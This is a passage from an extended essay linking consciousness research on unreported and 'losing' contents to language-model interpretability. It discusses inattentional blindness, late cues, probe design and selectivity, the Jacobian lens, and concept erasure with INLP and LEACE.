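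A rough calculation suggests that if all 18 were excluded, about 57 percent of the others would still have been right, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. Oddly, the 601 people who were only moderately confident they had noticed nothing did no better than chance. The result for the most confident group is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The reviewers also pointed out that the experiments had no full-attention trial to show how visible the object was, and that many earlier studies had asked more than one question. One reviewer suggested that a correct guess might reflect the kind of unconscious influence seen in masked priming. Nartker and colleagues accept this possibility. They say their main claim is that some information remains, and they describe their claim about residual awareness as tentative.

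The main claim by itself matters for access, because a correct answer to a forced choice is a form of report. A little information about the object was available when someone asked the right question, though not available enough for people to mention it unprompted. A single yes-or-no question measures both how accessible the content is and how cautious the person is about saying yes, so a "no" is not enough to show that the content was inaccessible.

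### Rival explanations of a missing report

Even an honest and unbiased "no" has several possible explanations. One is that the brain processed only the object's simplest features. The responses to contours and illusory shapes count against this, as does the fact that people notice their own names. But the brain may well process an object less when the task leads people to filter it out.

Another explanation is that people experienced the object and immediately forgot it, which Jeremy Wolfe called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris describe a test of this that left viewers almost no time to forget. Becklen and Cervone stopped the umbrella film while the woman was halfway across the screen, and only 7 percent of viewers reported her, compared with 33 percent when the film stopped just after she had left. In a related experiment, viewers chose immediately between pictures of the woman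 and of a boy holding a soda can. After correction for guessing, only 30 percent had noticed her. Any forgetting would have to be so fast that it could hardly be separated from seeing. Nartker and colleagues add that forgetting cannot fully explain the failure to notice, because people can still report some of the object's features.

A milder version, which Simons called inattentional agnosia, is that people see an object but do not register what it is or that it is new. This fits a viewer who mistook the gorilla for another player in black. It fits less well with people who can pick out the object's colour and form, since those features would normally be enough to show that it is new.

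According to workspace theory, the brain processed the object but the person never gained access to it. The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme agree that the person lacked access, but argue that people may experience things they cannot access. For Lamme, feedback loops within the visual system are sufficient for experience. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes this as the view that consciousness overflows what a person can retrieve and use. The two camps disagree about what viewers of the film experienced, but both views are compatible with the claim that the representation of the gorilla lost a competition for access.

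The explanations that make different predictions about access are that the information never formed, that it formed and then vanished, and that it remained usable but was not used. One way to tell them apart is to try to strengthen any remaining information after the stimulus has gone.

### Cues that arrive after the stimulus

In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues showed people a barely visible striped patch and, after it had disappeared, drew attention to the place where it had been. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, from the same group, report in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) that the late cue improved people's accuracy about the patch and raised their ratings of its visibility. The effect was still robust when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch. The cue could not add anything to the stimulus, so the brain must have kept information about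 the patch that it would not otherwise have used.

A late cue might instead have sharpened a faint memory of something people had already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* by asking people to reproduce the angle of the stripes. Guesses produce errors spread evenly over all angles, while even imprecise information about the patch makes errors cluster around zero. The researchers fitted a mixture of the two patterns to estimate separately how often people guessed and how precise they were when they did not. Late cues mostly reduced guessing, as one would expect if the cue gave people access to a patch they would otherwise have missed.

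This is the best human evidence that a representation can be usable before anything uses it, but it doesn't show that a competitor displaced the representation. The patch was faint, and no demanding task competed with it. The cue strengthened the patch's representation directly rather than weakening a competitor, so the patch may have gone unused only because its representation was too weak.

Rimsky Robert and colleagues extended the method to masked words, using a spoken word as the cue. The written word appeared for 12 to 48 milliseconds, and the spoken word began about 215 milliseconds after it disappeared. After seeing "hedgehog", for example, a person might hear the related word "porcupine" or the unrelated word "automaton". Related cues made people better at naming the written word. Guessing from the cue could explain some of this improvement, but people also became better at telling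 whether a written word had appeared at all. They did not become better at saying whether it was in capitals or where on the screen it had been. The late cue had made the word's identity available but not its case or location, so one property of a stimulus may still be usable after another has been lost.

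## Which conditions make an unused pattern a losing content

Late cues show that the brain can keep a trace of a word that it would not otherwise have used. Calling this trace a content assumes that a pattern of activity can be about something even when the system doesn't use it. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject that assumption and hold that a pattern has no content unless the system uses it. On their view, "unused content" is a contradiction, so an unused pattern cannot be a content that lost a competition.

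### Whether an unused pattern has any content

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) works out what this view requires of a language model. She divides the model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns each input into a vector, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. She suggests that the vectors represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information to perform a given task, and if a vector could in principle misrepresent the property.

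In one of her invented examples, BERT, an early transformer, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it processed "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if BERT uses parts of speech to determine whether a sentence is grammatical. A probe might read the part of speech perfectly from BERT's activations even if BERT doesn't use that information for this task.

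Harding draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a component of a system represents something when the correlation between the two helps explain how the system performs a task that it has learned or that selection has favoured. Shea calls a correlation exploitable if it holds across a range of cases and for a single underlying reason. Harding argues that a successful probe shows that information is exploitable, but not that the rest of the model exploits it. To show that the model does exploit it, a researcher has to reduce the information, leave the vector otherwise unchanged, and find that the model does worse at the task.

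In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues make a similar argument about the brain. They start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal needs a receiver. For example, the current in a thermostat's wire is information because a heater responds to it. They argue that many brain researchers treat themselves as the receiver, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. A cell in V1 may fire whenever an edge appears, but if its firing rate never influences V2 or any other area that V1 projects to, that rate is not part of the brain's code for edges. It may be a by-product, even if it correlates with what the animal does.

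In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against inferring that the brain represents something because we can decode it, an inference they call the decoder's dictum. Their main reason is that a classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, researchers using brain scans have decoded the direction of motion better from V1 than from V5, the area specialised for motion. This seems to be due to a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding doesn't show that the brain uses the information, or even that it could.

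Theories that define representation by information alone can count an unused pattern as a representation, just as smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone is looking. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that such theories make probes directly relevant to what a language model represents.

The two sides partly mean different things by "representation". According to Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, neuroscientists commonly mean activity that varies with something of interest, while philosophers and psychologists commonly mean a state that plays a role, such as carrying information for a user. An unused pattern can be a representation in the first sense but not the second.

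An unused pattern can be a losing content only if some part of the network could use it, whatever we decide to call a representation. If only the researcher's probe can read the pattern, and no later layer would respond to it under any circumstances, then it could not have lost a competition, because winning would have made no difference.

### Whether being usable is enough

Defenders of unused contents can reply that a content need not be in use now, as long as the system would use it under other conditions. This is compatible with de-Wit and colleagues' view, since their example of a by-product is a response that never influences anything else.

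The reply is right, but "usable" should mean that the later parts of the same network, with their existing weights, could use the pattern in its existing form. In a looser sense, a face is usable as soon as signals leave the eye, because the cells that carry them contain all the visual information the brain will get about a scene, including whose face is in it. But the brain needs several more stages of processing before it can act on the face, while a flexible enough classifier can skip those stages and extract almost anything.

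Keeping the original pattern fixed and changing something else would be a better test of whether the model can use it than finding another text on which the model uses the same content. In the example of Anna in Lisbon and Ben in Oslo, a researcher could ask for Anna's city instead of Ben's. If replacing the Lisbon pattern at the final position now changes the answer, the model can evidently use patterns of that kind. But changing the question also changes what attention brings to the final position, so the model may have built a new and better Lisbon pattern there, and the old one may have been useless.

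We also need to decide what counts as the same content. Harding defines representation relative to a task, which fits the idea that a pattern can be used for one question and not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection matters here because if the Lisbon pattern had one content for the question about Anna and none for the question about Ben, no single content could win in one case and lose in the other. We need to be able to say that a pattern stands for Lisbon across a family of tasks, even if the model uses it in only some of them.

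*Representation in large language models* also drops Harding's requirement that a vector be able to misrepresent, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The requirement still suggests a useful check. If a researcher replaces the Lisbon pattern with one for Madrid and the content later comes into use, the model should start making mistakes that fit Madrid, which would show that this particular pattern had gained influence.

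Workspace theorists also regard some information in the brain as unusable. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, list three kinds of information that may be permanently inaccessible. Some is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons and never appears as activity. Some is spread over so many cells that no small group represents it, as with the information about faces implicit in V1 activity. Some is represented explicitly by active neurons that lack the two-way connections to the workspace, which may be why people have no access to the systems that control their breathing.

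A transformer has rough counterparts to all three: information in its weights, information that only a complicated probe can extract, and a pattern that drives one output but has no route to any others. None of these would have lost a competition, although the model might be unable to report any of them.

### Weak contents and crowded-out contents

Dehaene and colleagues propose classifying contents that could reach the workspace by the strength of the activity that the stimulus itself produces and by whether the person is attending to it. The classes are subliminal, preconscious and conscious, and the conscious class normally requires a stimulus to be both strong and attended.

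Subliminal activity travels forward through the brain and fades within a second or two. Without attention, it is slight and causes little or no priming. With attention, it can reach the level of meaning and cause short-lived priming, but the person still cannot report the stimulus. Preconscious activity is much more robust. It can be intense, persist for a few hundred milliseconds in local loops, and cause priming at several levels of processing, but it does not reach the parietal and frontal network that would make it reportable. Conscious activity does reach that network, and the person can then maintain it at will.

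The classes make different predictions about what will happen if one of the two variables changes:

- A subliminal stimulus that gains attention should prime more strongly but remain unreportable. If it gains strength, it should become conscious if the person is attending to it and preconscious if not.
- A preconscious stimulus that gains attention should quickly become reportable, although nothing about the stimulus has changed. Making it stronger may not help, unless it becomes strong enough to attract attention by itself.
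- A conscious stimulus should become preconscious if attention moves away and subliminal if its signal is weakened enough.

Experiments on the attentional blink, in which people miss a normally visible item because they are attending to another task, support the claim that preconscious activity can be strong. In one such experiment, the response over the visual areas to a word people missed was large for about 180 milliseconds and almost the same as the response to a word they saw. Yet they gave the missed word the lowest visibility rating, the one they used when no word had appeared.

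The taxonomy also reconciles some conflicting brain scans. One group of researchers had found that only activity at the back of the brain followed a stimulus's visibility, which seems to count against the workspace. But the participants were attending to something else, so Dehaene and colleagues argue that the study compared subliminal stimuli with preconscious ones, neither of which should reach the frontal cortex. This reading is reasonable, but they applied it after the results were known. It also assumes that the participants could not have reported the unmasked stimuli while they were busy, which the study had not tested trial by trial.

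A content can be "preconscious" without having lost to a rival. Dehaene and colleagues define the term by a lack of attention and give an occupied workspace as one example of a cause. A gorilla that viewers filtered out because it was black would also be preconscious. So if people can report a content once they attend to it, this shows that it was preconscious, but not that a rival had been keeping it out.

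In a transformer it is also harder to tell a weak content from one that a rival has crowded out. Attention gives each earlier position i a score aᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Suppose Lisbon has a score of 1, Oslo has a score of 5, and there is nothing else to attend to. Lisbon gets about 2 percent of the weight. If Oslo is removed, Lisbon gets all of it, however low its score. In a brain, a very weak stimulus should stay below threshold even when nothing competes with it. But the weights in a single attention operation must sum to 1, so almost any content gains weight when a rival is deleted. That gain alone is therefore poor evidence that the content was strong enough to be comparable to a preconscious stimulus.

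### Why losing does not mean having no effect

Human evidence suggests that losing contents can still affect behavior, so a pattern that a researcher can remove without changing anything is probably not a good candidate. Masked numbers shift response times, and on the 2006 taxonomy a preconscious stimulus should have more influence than a masked one, even though it is not generally available. If a content in a network lost the kind of competition the theory describes, the network should be unable to report it or use it flexibly, but some narrow effects may well remain.

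An experiment by Kunde and colleagues (2003), cited by Dehaene and colleagues, suggests where narrow effects end. After a trial in which the prime was linked to the wrong response, people tend to be more careful, so the next conflict interferes less with their performance. Kunde and colleagues found this adjustment after visible conflicts but not after hidden ones. Once people had become more careful, however, the extra control also applied to hidden primes. People could thus apply a strategy already in force to an unseen stimulus, but the stimulus did not prompt them to adopt one. Lau and Passingham's hidden task cues make this distinction slightly less clear, since they affected which of two familiar tasks people prepared.

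A completely inert pattern could still be a loser, because the theory does not require every loser to leave a measurable effect. A content might be processed only by circuits that don't influence anything the researcher records. The human evidence for effects of unattended stimuli is also less secure than the taxonomy suggests, because Nobre and colleagues no longer found an overall effect after correcting for publication bias.

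Finding that a pattern has no measurable effect usually favours the explanation that it is a mere by-product, and is not evidence that it lost a competition. Suppose that 2 in 10 losing contents have no measurable effect, compared with 9 in 10 by-products. These figures are invented, but by-products do seem more likely to have no effect. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should favour the by-product by 9 to 2 after finding no effect.

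Researchers therefore need to state which behaviours count as general uses of the content, such as naming it, drawing an inference from it and basing a choice on it, and which count as narrow effects, such as a small change in the probability of a related word. A losing content should have no general uses, but it may still have narrow effects. A researcher who treats every small effect as proof of use would reject the pattern that the theory predicts.

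### Six explanations for the same finding

Ritchie and colleagues describe a human experiment in which information seems to be present but not used. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people's brains while they judged the shapes of objects. The category of a shape could be decoded from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects, only when they answered correctly. This suggests that only the later area's information guided the answers.

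The early information may not have lost a competition. The early areas respond to edges, and shapes of different categories have different edges, so the category may have been readable there as a side effect. Or the later area may have built its own pattern from the early one and sometimes failed, in which case the early information was used. The same finding in a transformer has at least six explanations, which predict different results when a researcher intervenes on the model.

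| Explanation | Why the content appears unused | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of the input | The pattern accompanies something the network needs, but no later layer responds to it | Changing only this pattern affects no behaviour, even when no rival is present |
| Used by a behaviour not tested | The researcher measured the wrong outputs | Removing the pattern changes another task or a finer measure, with no change to any rival |
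| Redundant copy | The network has the same information elsewhere and relies on that | Removing one copy has no effect, but removing all copies together does |
| Already used at an earlier layer | Later layers work with a result that the network derived from the content | Removing the content before the layer that uses it changes the output, while removing it afterwards does not |
| Suppressed by a dedicated local circuit | One component blocks the content's route to a particular output | Disabling that component restores that one use, whatever the shared channel contains |
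| Displaced from a shared channel | A rival occupies the channel that would have made the content generally available | Weakening the rival, with the content unchanged, restores several different uses together |

The by-product explanation is the default, because a vector that identifies a word also reveals many incidental facts about it. A probe might decode from the vector for "Lisbon" that the word has six letters, although the model is only tracking where Anna lives. *Conditional probing* (2021) helps test this explanation by measuring the usable information in a representation beyond a chosen baseline. If a layer adds nothing about a property to what a probe could already get from the input words, there is little reason to think the network computed that property. Even a large addition wouldn't show that the network uses the information.

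Redundant copies and earlier use are easy to mistake for a loss because editing the unused pattern has no effect. In both cases, however, the model does use the content. If it has already used "Lisbon" to infer that Anna speaks Portuguese, the city's name may remain in later layers. Removing it there changes nothing, but it would be odd to say that Lisbon lost. With a redundant copy, one pattern is unused, but the model uses the same content from another copy.

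Local suppression comes closest to displacement, since it can involve real competition. Two answers may inhibit each other, so that strengthening one weakens the other. The masked digits in Del Cul and colleagues' recordings seemed to compete with their masks in this way, early in visual processing and well before any workspace was involved. A language model might similarly contain a component that stops it from repeating a word it has just used. The suppressed word would be present, usable and blocked, and it would return when the component was disabled. But the component blocks only that word's route to the output. The model could still use the word in its reasoning or in a later choice.

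A content displaced from a workspace should lose many uses at once, so researchers need to test several. If weakening "Oslo" only makes the model more likely to name Lisbon, the evidence is insufficient. It is much stronger if the model also becomes able to identify the language spoken in Anna's city and choose the right map for her.

Several tests can still depend on one shared step. If the model answers the question about language by first retrieving the name of the city, anything that blocks the name will also block the language. The three tests would then succeed or fail together even without a broadcast. The uses should therefore depend on different parts of the network, which a researcher can check by disabling the part that supports one use and confirming that the others still work.

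The joint loss of several independent uses would not identify the cause, because a content that is too weak, or in a form that later layers cannot use, will also fail every test. A displaced content, by contrast, recovers when only its rival changes. While the content is excluded, the rival should also be available for naming, inference and choice, because otherwise it was not holding a shared channel.

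The closest human case that Dehaene and colleagues mention is the psychological refractory period, the delay when two tasks arrive in quick succession. The brain puts the second task on hold while it works on the first, and the second stimulus may enter the workspace once the workspace is free. This is better evidence of competition than a late cue, because nothing has to strengthen the second stimulus. But a bottleneck that affected only the choice of a response would produce the same delay, so the experiment would also have to show that the person could not report or reason about the second stimulus during the delay.

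## How to show that a content is present

Researchers need to show that the model represents Lisbon before they can test whether its representation of Oslo kept the Lisbon representation from being used. They usually look for the Lisbon representation with a linear probe. Training the probe is easy, but ruling out other reasons it might succeed takes most of the work.

### Training and testing a probe

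The researcher first chooses a property, a layer and a position. In the earlier example, "Anna lives in Lisbon. Ben lives in Oslo. Ben's city is", the property could be Anna's city, the layer one near the middle of the model, and the position the final word "is", where the model is about to answer. A researcher who tries all 40 layers of a model should pick the layer on one set of texts and score it on another, because the best of 40 noisy results will look good partly by luck.

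The researcher then runs the model on a few thousand texts of this kind, records the vector at the chosen layer and position, and labels each vector with Anna's city. The model's weights stay fixed. The two cities have to vary independently, because if Lisbon always appeared with Oslo, a probe could predict Anna's city from Ben's.

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether Anna lives in Lisbon, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

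P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the recorded vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For properties with more than two values, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A gives each possible answer a score and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

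A probe trained on vectors with 4,000 entries has 4,000 weights to adjust. With only 2,000 training texts, it can usually fit the labels perfectly even if they are random, so only its accuracy on new texts is evidence that the content is present.

The new texts should also use different wording. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, test for France with phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". A probe trained on "Anna lives in Lisbon" could be tested on "Anna's flat is near the Belém Tower". If the probe fails, the model may not have inferred the city, so the researcher should also ask the model where Anna lives. Gurnee and colleagues vary the wording when they build the probe. For each content, they average the activations from prompts that give different clues to it and ask different questions about it, then subtract the average for all the contents.

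### Information that was already in the input

A probe's high accuracy may only show that the property was easy to read from the words of the text. To check this, one can train the same kind of probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer. The embedding at the final position encodes only the word "is", so a probe on any layer would do better than a probe on that embedding. A fairer baseline averages the embeddings of all the words in the text. This average shows that the text mentions Lisbon and Oslo, but not who lives in which city.

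A second baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. Its attention still mixes earlier words into the final vector, so a probe may find Lisbon there even though the network has learned nothing.

Probes can be almost as accurate on an untrained baseline network as on the trained model. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from the language model ELMo. The probes were 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors.

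A content that was already in the input can still lose a competition. The digits in the masked priming experiments, for example, were in the stimulus. But the researcher needs to show that the trained model carried the fact that Anna lives in Lisbon as far as the final position.

### Probes that memorise

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

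Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how far such memorising can get. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Walk" might be an adjective in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

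On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was barely more accurate but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

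Selectivity was also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

In the running example, a researcher might ask whether the final vector encodes the language spoken in Anna's city. Suppose there are 100 cities and five equally common languages, so guessing is right 20 percent of the time (all figures here are invented). A linear probe is 88 percent accurate on the real languages and 55 percent accurate when each city is assigned a random language. Its selectivity is the difference, 33 points. A larger probe scores 91 and 87 percent, so its selectivity is 4 points. The larger probe is 3 points more accurate on the real languages but 32 points more accurate on the random ones, which it can only memorise, so the linear probe is better evidence that the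 vector encodes the language. A selectivity of 33 points is a difference in accuracy, not the percentage of texts in which the model represents the language.

The method does not work if the property is the city itself. Relabelling every Lisbon as Cairo and every Cairo as Quito gives the probe a task exactly as easy as the original, so selectivity would be near zero even if the city were present. The method is also uninformative if the test uses only new cities, because no probe can memorise random labels for cities absent from its training data, so the control score falls to chance for any probe. Accuracy on new cities is still a good test of memorising, and the researcher should report it separately.

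*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels do not isolate the probe's contribution, because a representation that identifies each word already contains what a probe needs to learn those labels. The paper's own probe scored 74.5 percent on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

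This objection is right, and it helps in the Lisbon case. A control score of 55 percent means the probe can recognise many of the cities from the final vector. That weakens the claim that the vector encodes the language but supports the claim that it encodes the city. Low selectivity is also not evidence that a content is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats what the probe used as an open question in such cases.

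The control should test for the shortcut that the probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have relied on position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had used more information than position.

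If the property is a number, such as a city's latitude, the probe is measured by its error, so there is no accuracy to subtract. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the items ten times and averages the resulting errors to get a control error. The score is 1 − (probe error / control error), so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the probe did no better than with shuffled values.

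### Correlated properties

Even a probe that has not memorised anything may detect the wrong property. Hewitt and Liang found that the larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspect it combined two separate clues, that the word was a name and that it ended in "s". ELMo's activations contained both clues, but this does not mean ELMo represented the company's name as a plural.

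Matched counterfactual pairs help with this problem. The two texts in a pair differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible, or they share the property and differ in a likely shortcut. Testing for Anna's city requires several kinds of pair, because swapping the two cities keeps the words the same but also changes Ben's city, which is the answer the model is about to give.

| Change to the text | What the probe's answer should do | Shortcut it would expose |
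|---|---|---|
| Exchange Lisbon and Oslo | Change from Lisbon to Oslo | Detecting which cities the text mentions |
| Put the sentence about Ben first | Stay at Lisbon | Reading the first city mentioned |
| Replace Lisbon with Madrid | Change from Lisbon to Madrid | Working back from Ben's city |

The probe should count as correct on a pair only if it gets both texts right. Some properties are harder to isolate. For example, Gurnee and colleagues compared JavaScript with matching Python code, but the two languages also differ in punctuation and keywords. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Jacobian lens, warns that a direction derived from contrasting examples may mix the intended concept with whatever else differs between them.

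### When a linear probe finds nothing

Content can be present even when a probe fails to decode it. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network answered about 95 percent of the problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations managed only about 20 percent. In those runs, the activations contained the information in a form that the network's output step could decode but the linear probe could not.

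Saurez and colleagues argue that this should be less common in ordinary transformers, because attention and the final output step read the residual stream linearly. They prove that any feature read in this way must lie in the same subspace, or set of directions, across contexts. But their definition covers only features that a linear step can recover, and the small network inside each layer is nonlinear, so it could use a content that a linear probe misses. A more flexible probe might find such a content, but it would also memorise more.

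### How the Jacobian lens works

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled. The Jacobian lens needs no labels. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues construct and use it in five steps:

1. They run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to its training data.
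2. They calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final residual stream at t and at each later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. They average the matrices over positions and passages, which leaves one matrix for each layer:

   J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

4. They multiply the activation h that they want to read by this matrix, then apply the model's usual rescaling and its output matrix W:

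   lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

5. They sort the vocabulary by the resulting scores and read the words at the top.

Averaging over many unrelated texts is meant to separate the pattern's general tendency from its effect in any one text. When the question in a text is which language Anna hears in the street, for example, the Lisbon pattern may mainly raise the probability of "Portuguese". Such effects should largely cancel out in the average, leaving the pattern's tendency to make the model output "Lisbon".

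An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and applies the output step directly to the intermediate activation. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model arranges information differently. *J-Space* compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates the kind of unstated intermediate step that the Jacobian lens can reveal.

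Each row of W·J(ℓ) is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of them could generally reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

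A probe finds correlations between activations and labels, while the lens is built from the effects of activations on the model's output. But these effects are averages, estimated from tiny changes to activations on other texts, so the lens doesn't show that the model uses a word's pattern in the text being studied.

### Contents that a probe finds and the lens does not

Suppose a well-controlled probe finds Lisbon at the final position, while the lens ranks "Oslo" near the top and "Lisbon" thousands of places lower. We would expect this result if Oslo had kept Lisbon out of a shared channel for contents that the model can put into words. Lisbon may therefore be a losing content, but there are several other explanations.

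The lens may have missed the content. It has one direction per token, so it has none for a word that the model splits into several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that "photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readouts from later layers make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack contents that the model could express or whether the lens fails to read them.

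The template lens is a partial remedy for words longer than one token. Claude writes passages that lead up to a word, and the model's activations just before the word would appear are averaged and compared with the averages for other words. The lens reads concepts of one to four tokens about equally well. But in early layers it sometimes shows the model's final answer too soon. In the running example that answer is the rival, Oslo, so the lens could make Oslo look dominant before it is. Using only cities with single-token names is safer.

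The researcher can also test the lens on a text where the content should be reportable. If the text ends "Anna's city is" and the model answers "Lisbon", the lens should show "Lisbon" in the middle layers as well as in the last few, where the lens mostly reflects the next word. If it doesn't, the researcher can conclude little from the low rank of "Lisbon" in the text about Ben.

The lens's output can also create the appearance of competition. Its probabilities sum to one, as next-word probabilities do, so the probability of "Lisbon" can fall merely because that of "Oslo" rises. The rank of "Lisbon" can fall for the same reason. The researcher should therefore also report the activation's raw score along the Lisbon direction, before rescaling and the softmax.

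Finally, a content may be absent from the lens because the model uses it without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for verb tense and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. Past-tense sentences raised this probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. In another test, the model continued a passage in the correct tense even though "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The model needed the tense, but not the word for it, to continue the passage, and nothing in these tests suggests that a rival had kept "past" out of the lens.

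### What to report before intervening

Before changing any activations, a researcher should report:

- the property, layer and position, and which texts they used to choose them
- how often the model answers the question about Ben correctly, and how often it can name Anna's city when asked
- the probe's accuracy on new cities and new wording, with the accuracy expected from guessing and the variation between training runs
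- the same probe's accuracy on averaged input embeddings and on an untrained copy of the network
- the real and control scores as well as the selectivity, and how they assigned the control labels
- the share of matched pairs that the probe gets right, separately for each kind of pair
- the raw lens scores and ranks of both the content and its suspected rival at every layer, and the number of tokens in each name
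- the lens readout from a text in which the model does report the content
- the probe's accuracy after they remove its J-space component

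## How to show that a content is not used

Suppose a probe can decode Lisbon from the vector at the final position of "Anna lives in Lisbon. Ben lives in Oslo. Ben's city is". To test whether the model uses this content there, a researcher can edit the vector to erase, replace or strengthen the content. Each edit tests something different, and any of them can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the content.

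### Erasing a content

Erasure tests whether the model needs the content. If a probe reads the content along a direction w of length one, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes everything the vector has along w. One removal is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same content along another direction. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear probe with weights W, multiplies every vector by a matrix P for which WP = 0, and trains a new probe on the result. It stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

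Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test of use in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, it should do worse at the task without it. The language model BERT identified words that were visible in its input 94.1 percent of the time. After they erased information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, accuracy fell to 61.9 percent. Removing the same number of random directions only lowered it to 89.7 percent, so most of the loss came from which directions they removed, not how many. Erasing information about where phrases start, which a probe could also read, did not lower accuracy.

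The same experiment shows how destructive INLP can be. To erase the grammatical relations between words, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Accuracy fell to 7.1 percent, but removing 738 random directions alone lowered it to 12.3 percent. Both removals left little of BERT's information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of them, random removal now did more damage than INLP. They also tried LEACE, a newer eraser that removes far fewer directions. When they erased fine-grained parts of speech with INLP, BERT's accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points. With LEACE it fell by 23 points, while the matching random removal had almost no effect. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much less than the INLP result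 suggested.

LEACE rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W is now a matrix that rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, rather than a probe. P keeps only the part that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from the original activation. For a yes-or-no property, this removes at most one direction from the rescaled activations.

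The guarantee covers only linear classifiers applied to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each part of a task. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 if Anna lives in Lisbon and −1 if she lives elsewhere, but the signs are reversed when the question is about Ben. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the entry averages zero whether or not Anna lives in Lisbon, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. Among the questions about Ben, however, the entry still shows perfectly whether Anna lives in Lisbon. To test whether the model uses this information when it answers questions about Ben, a researcher should fit the eraser to those questions alone.

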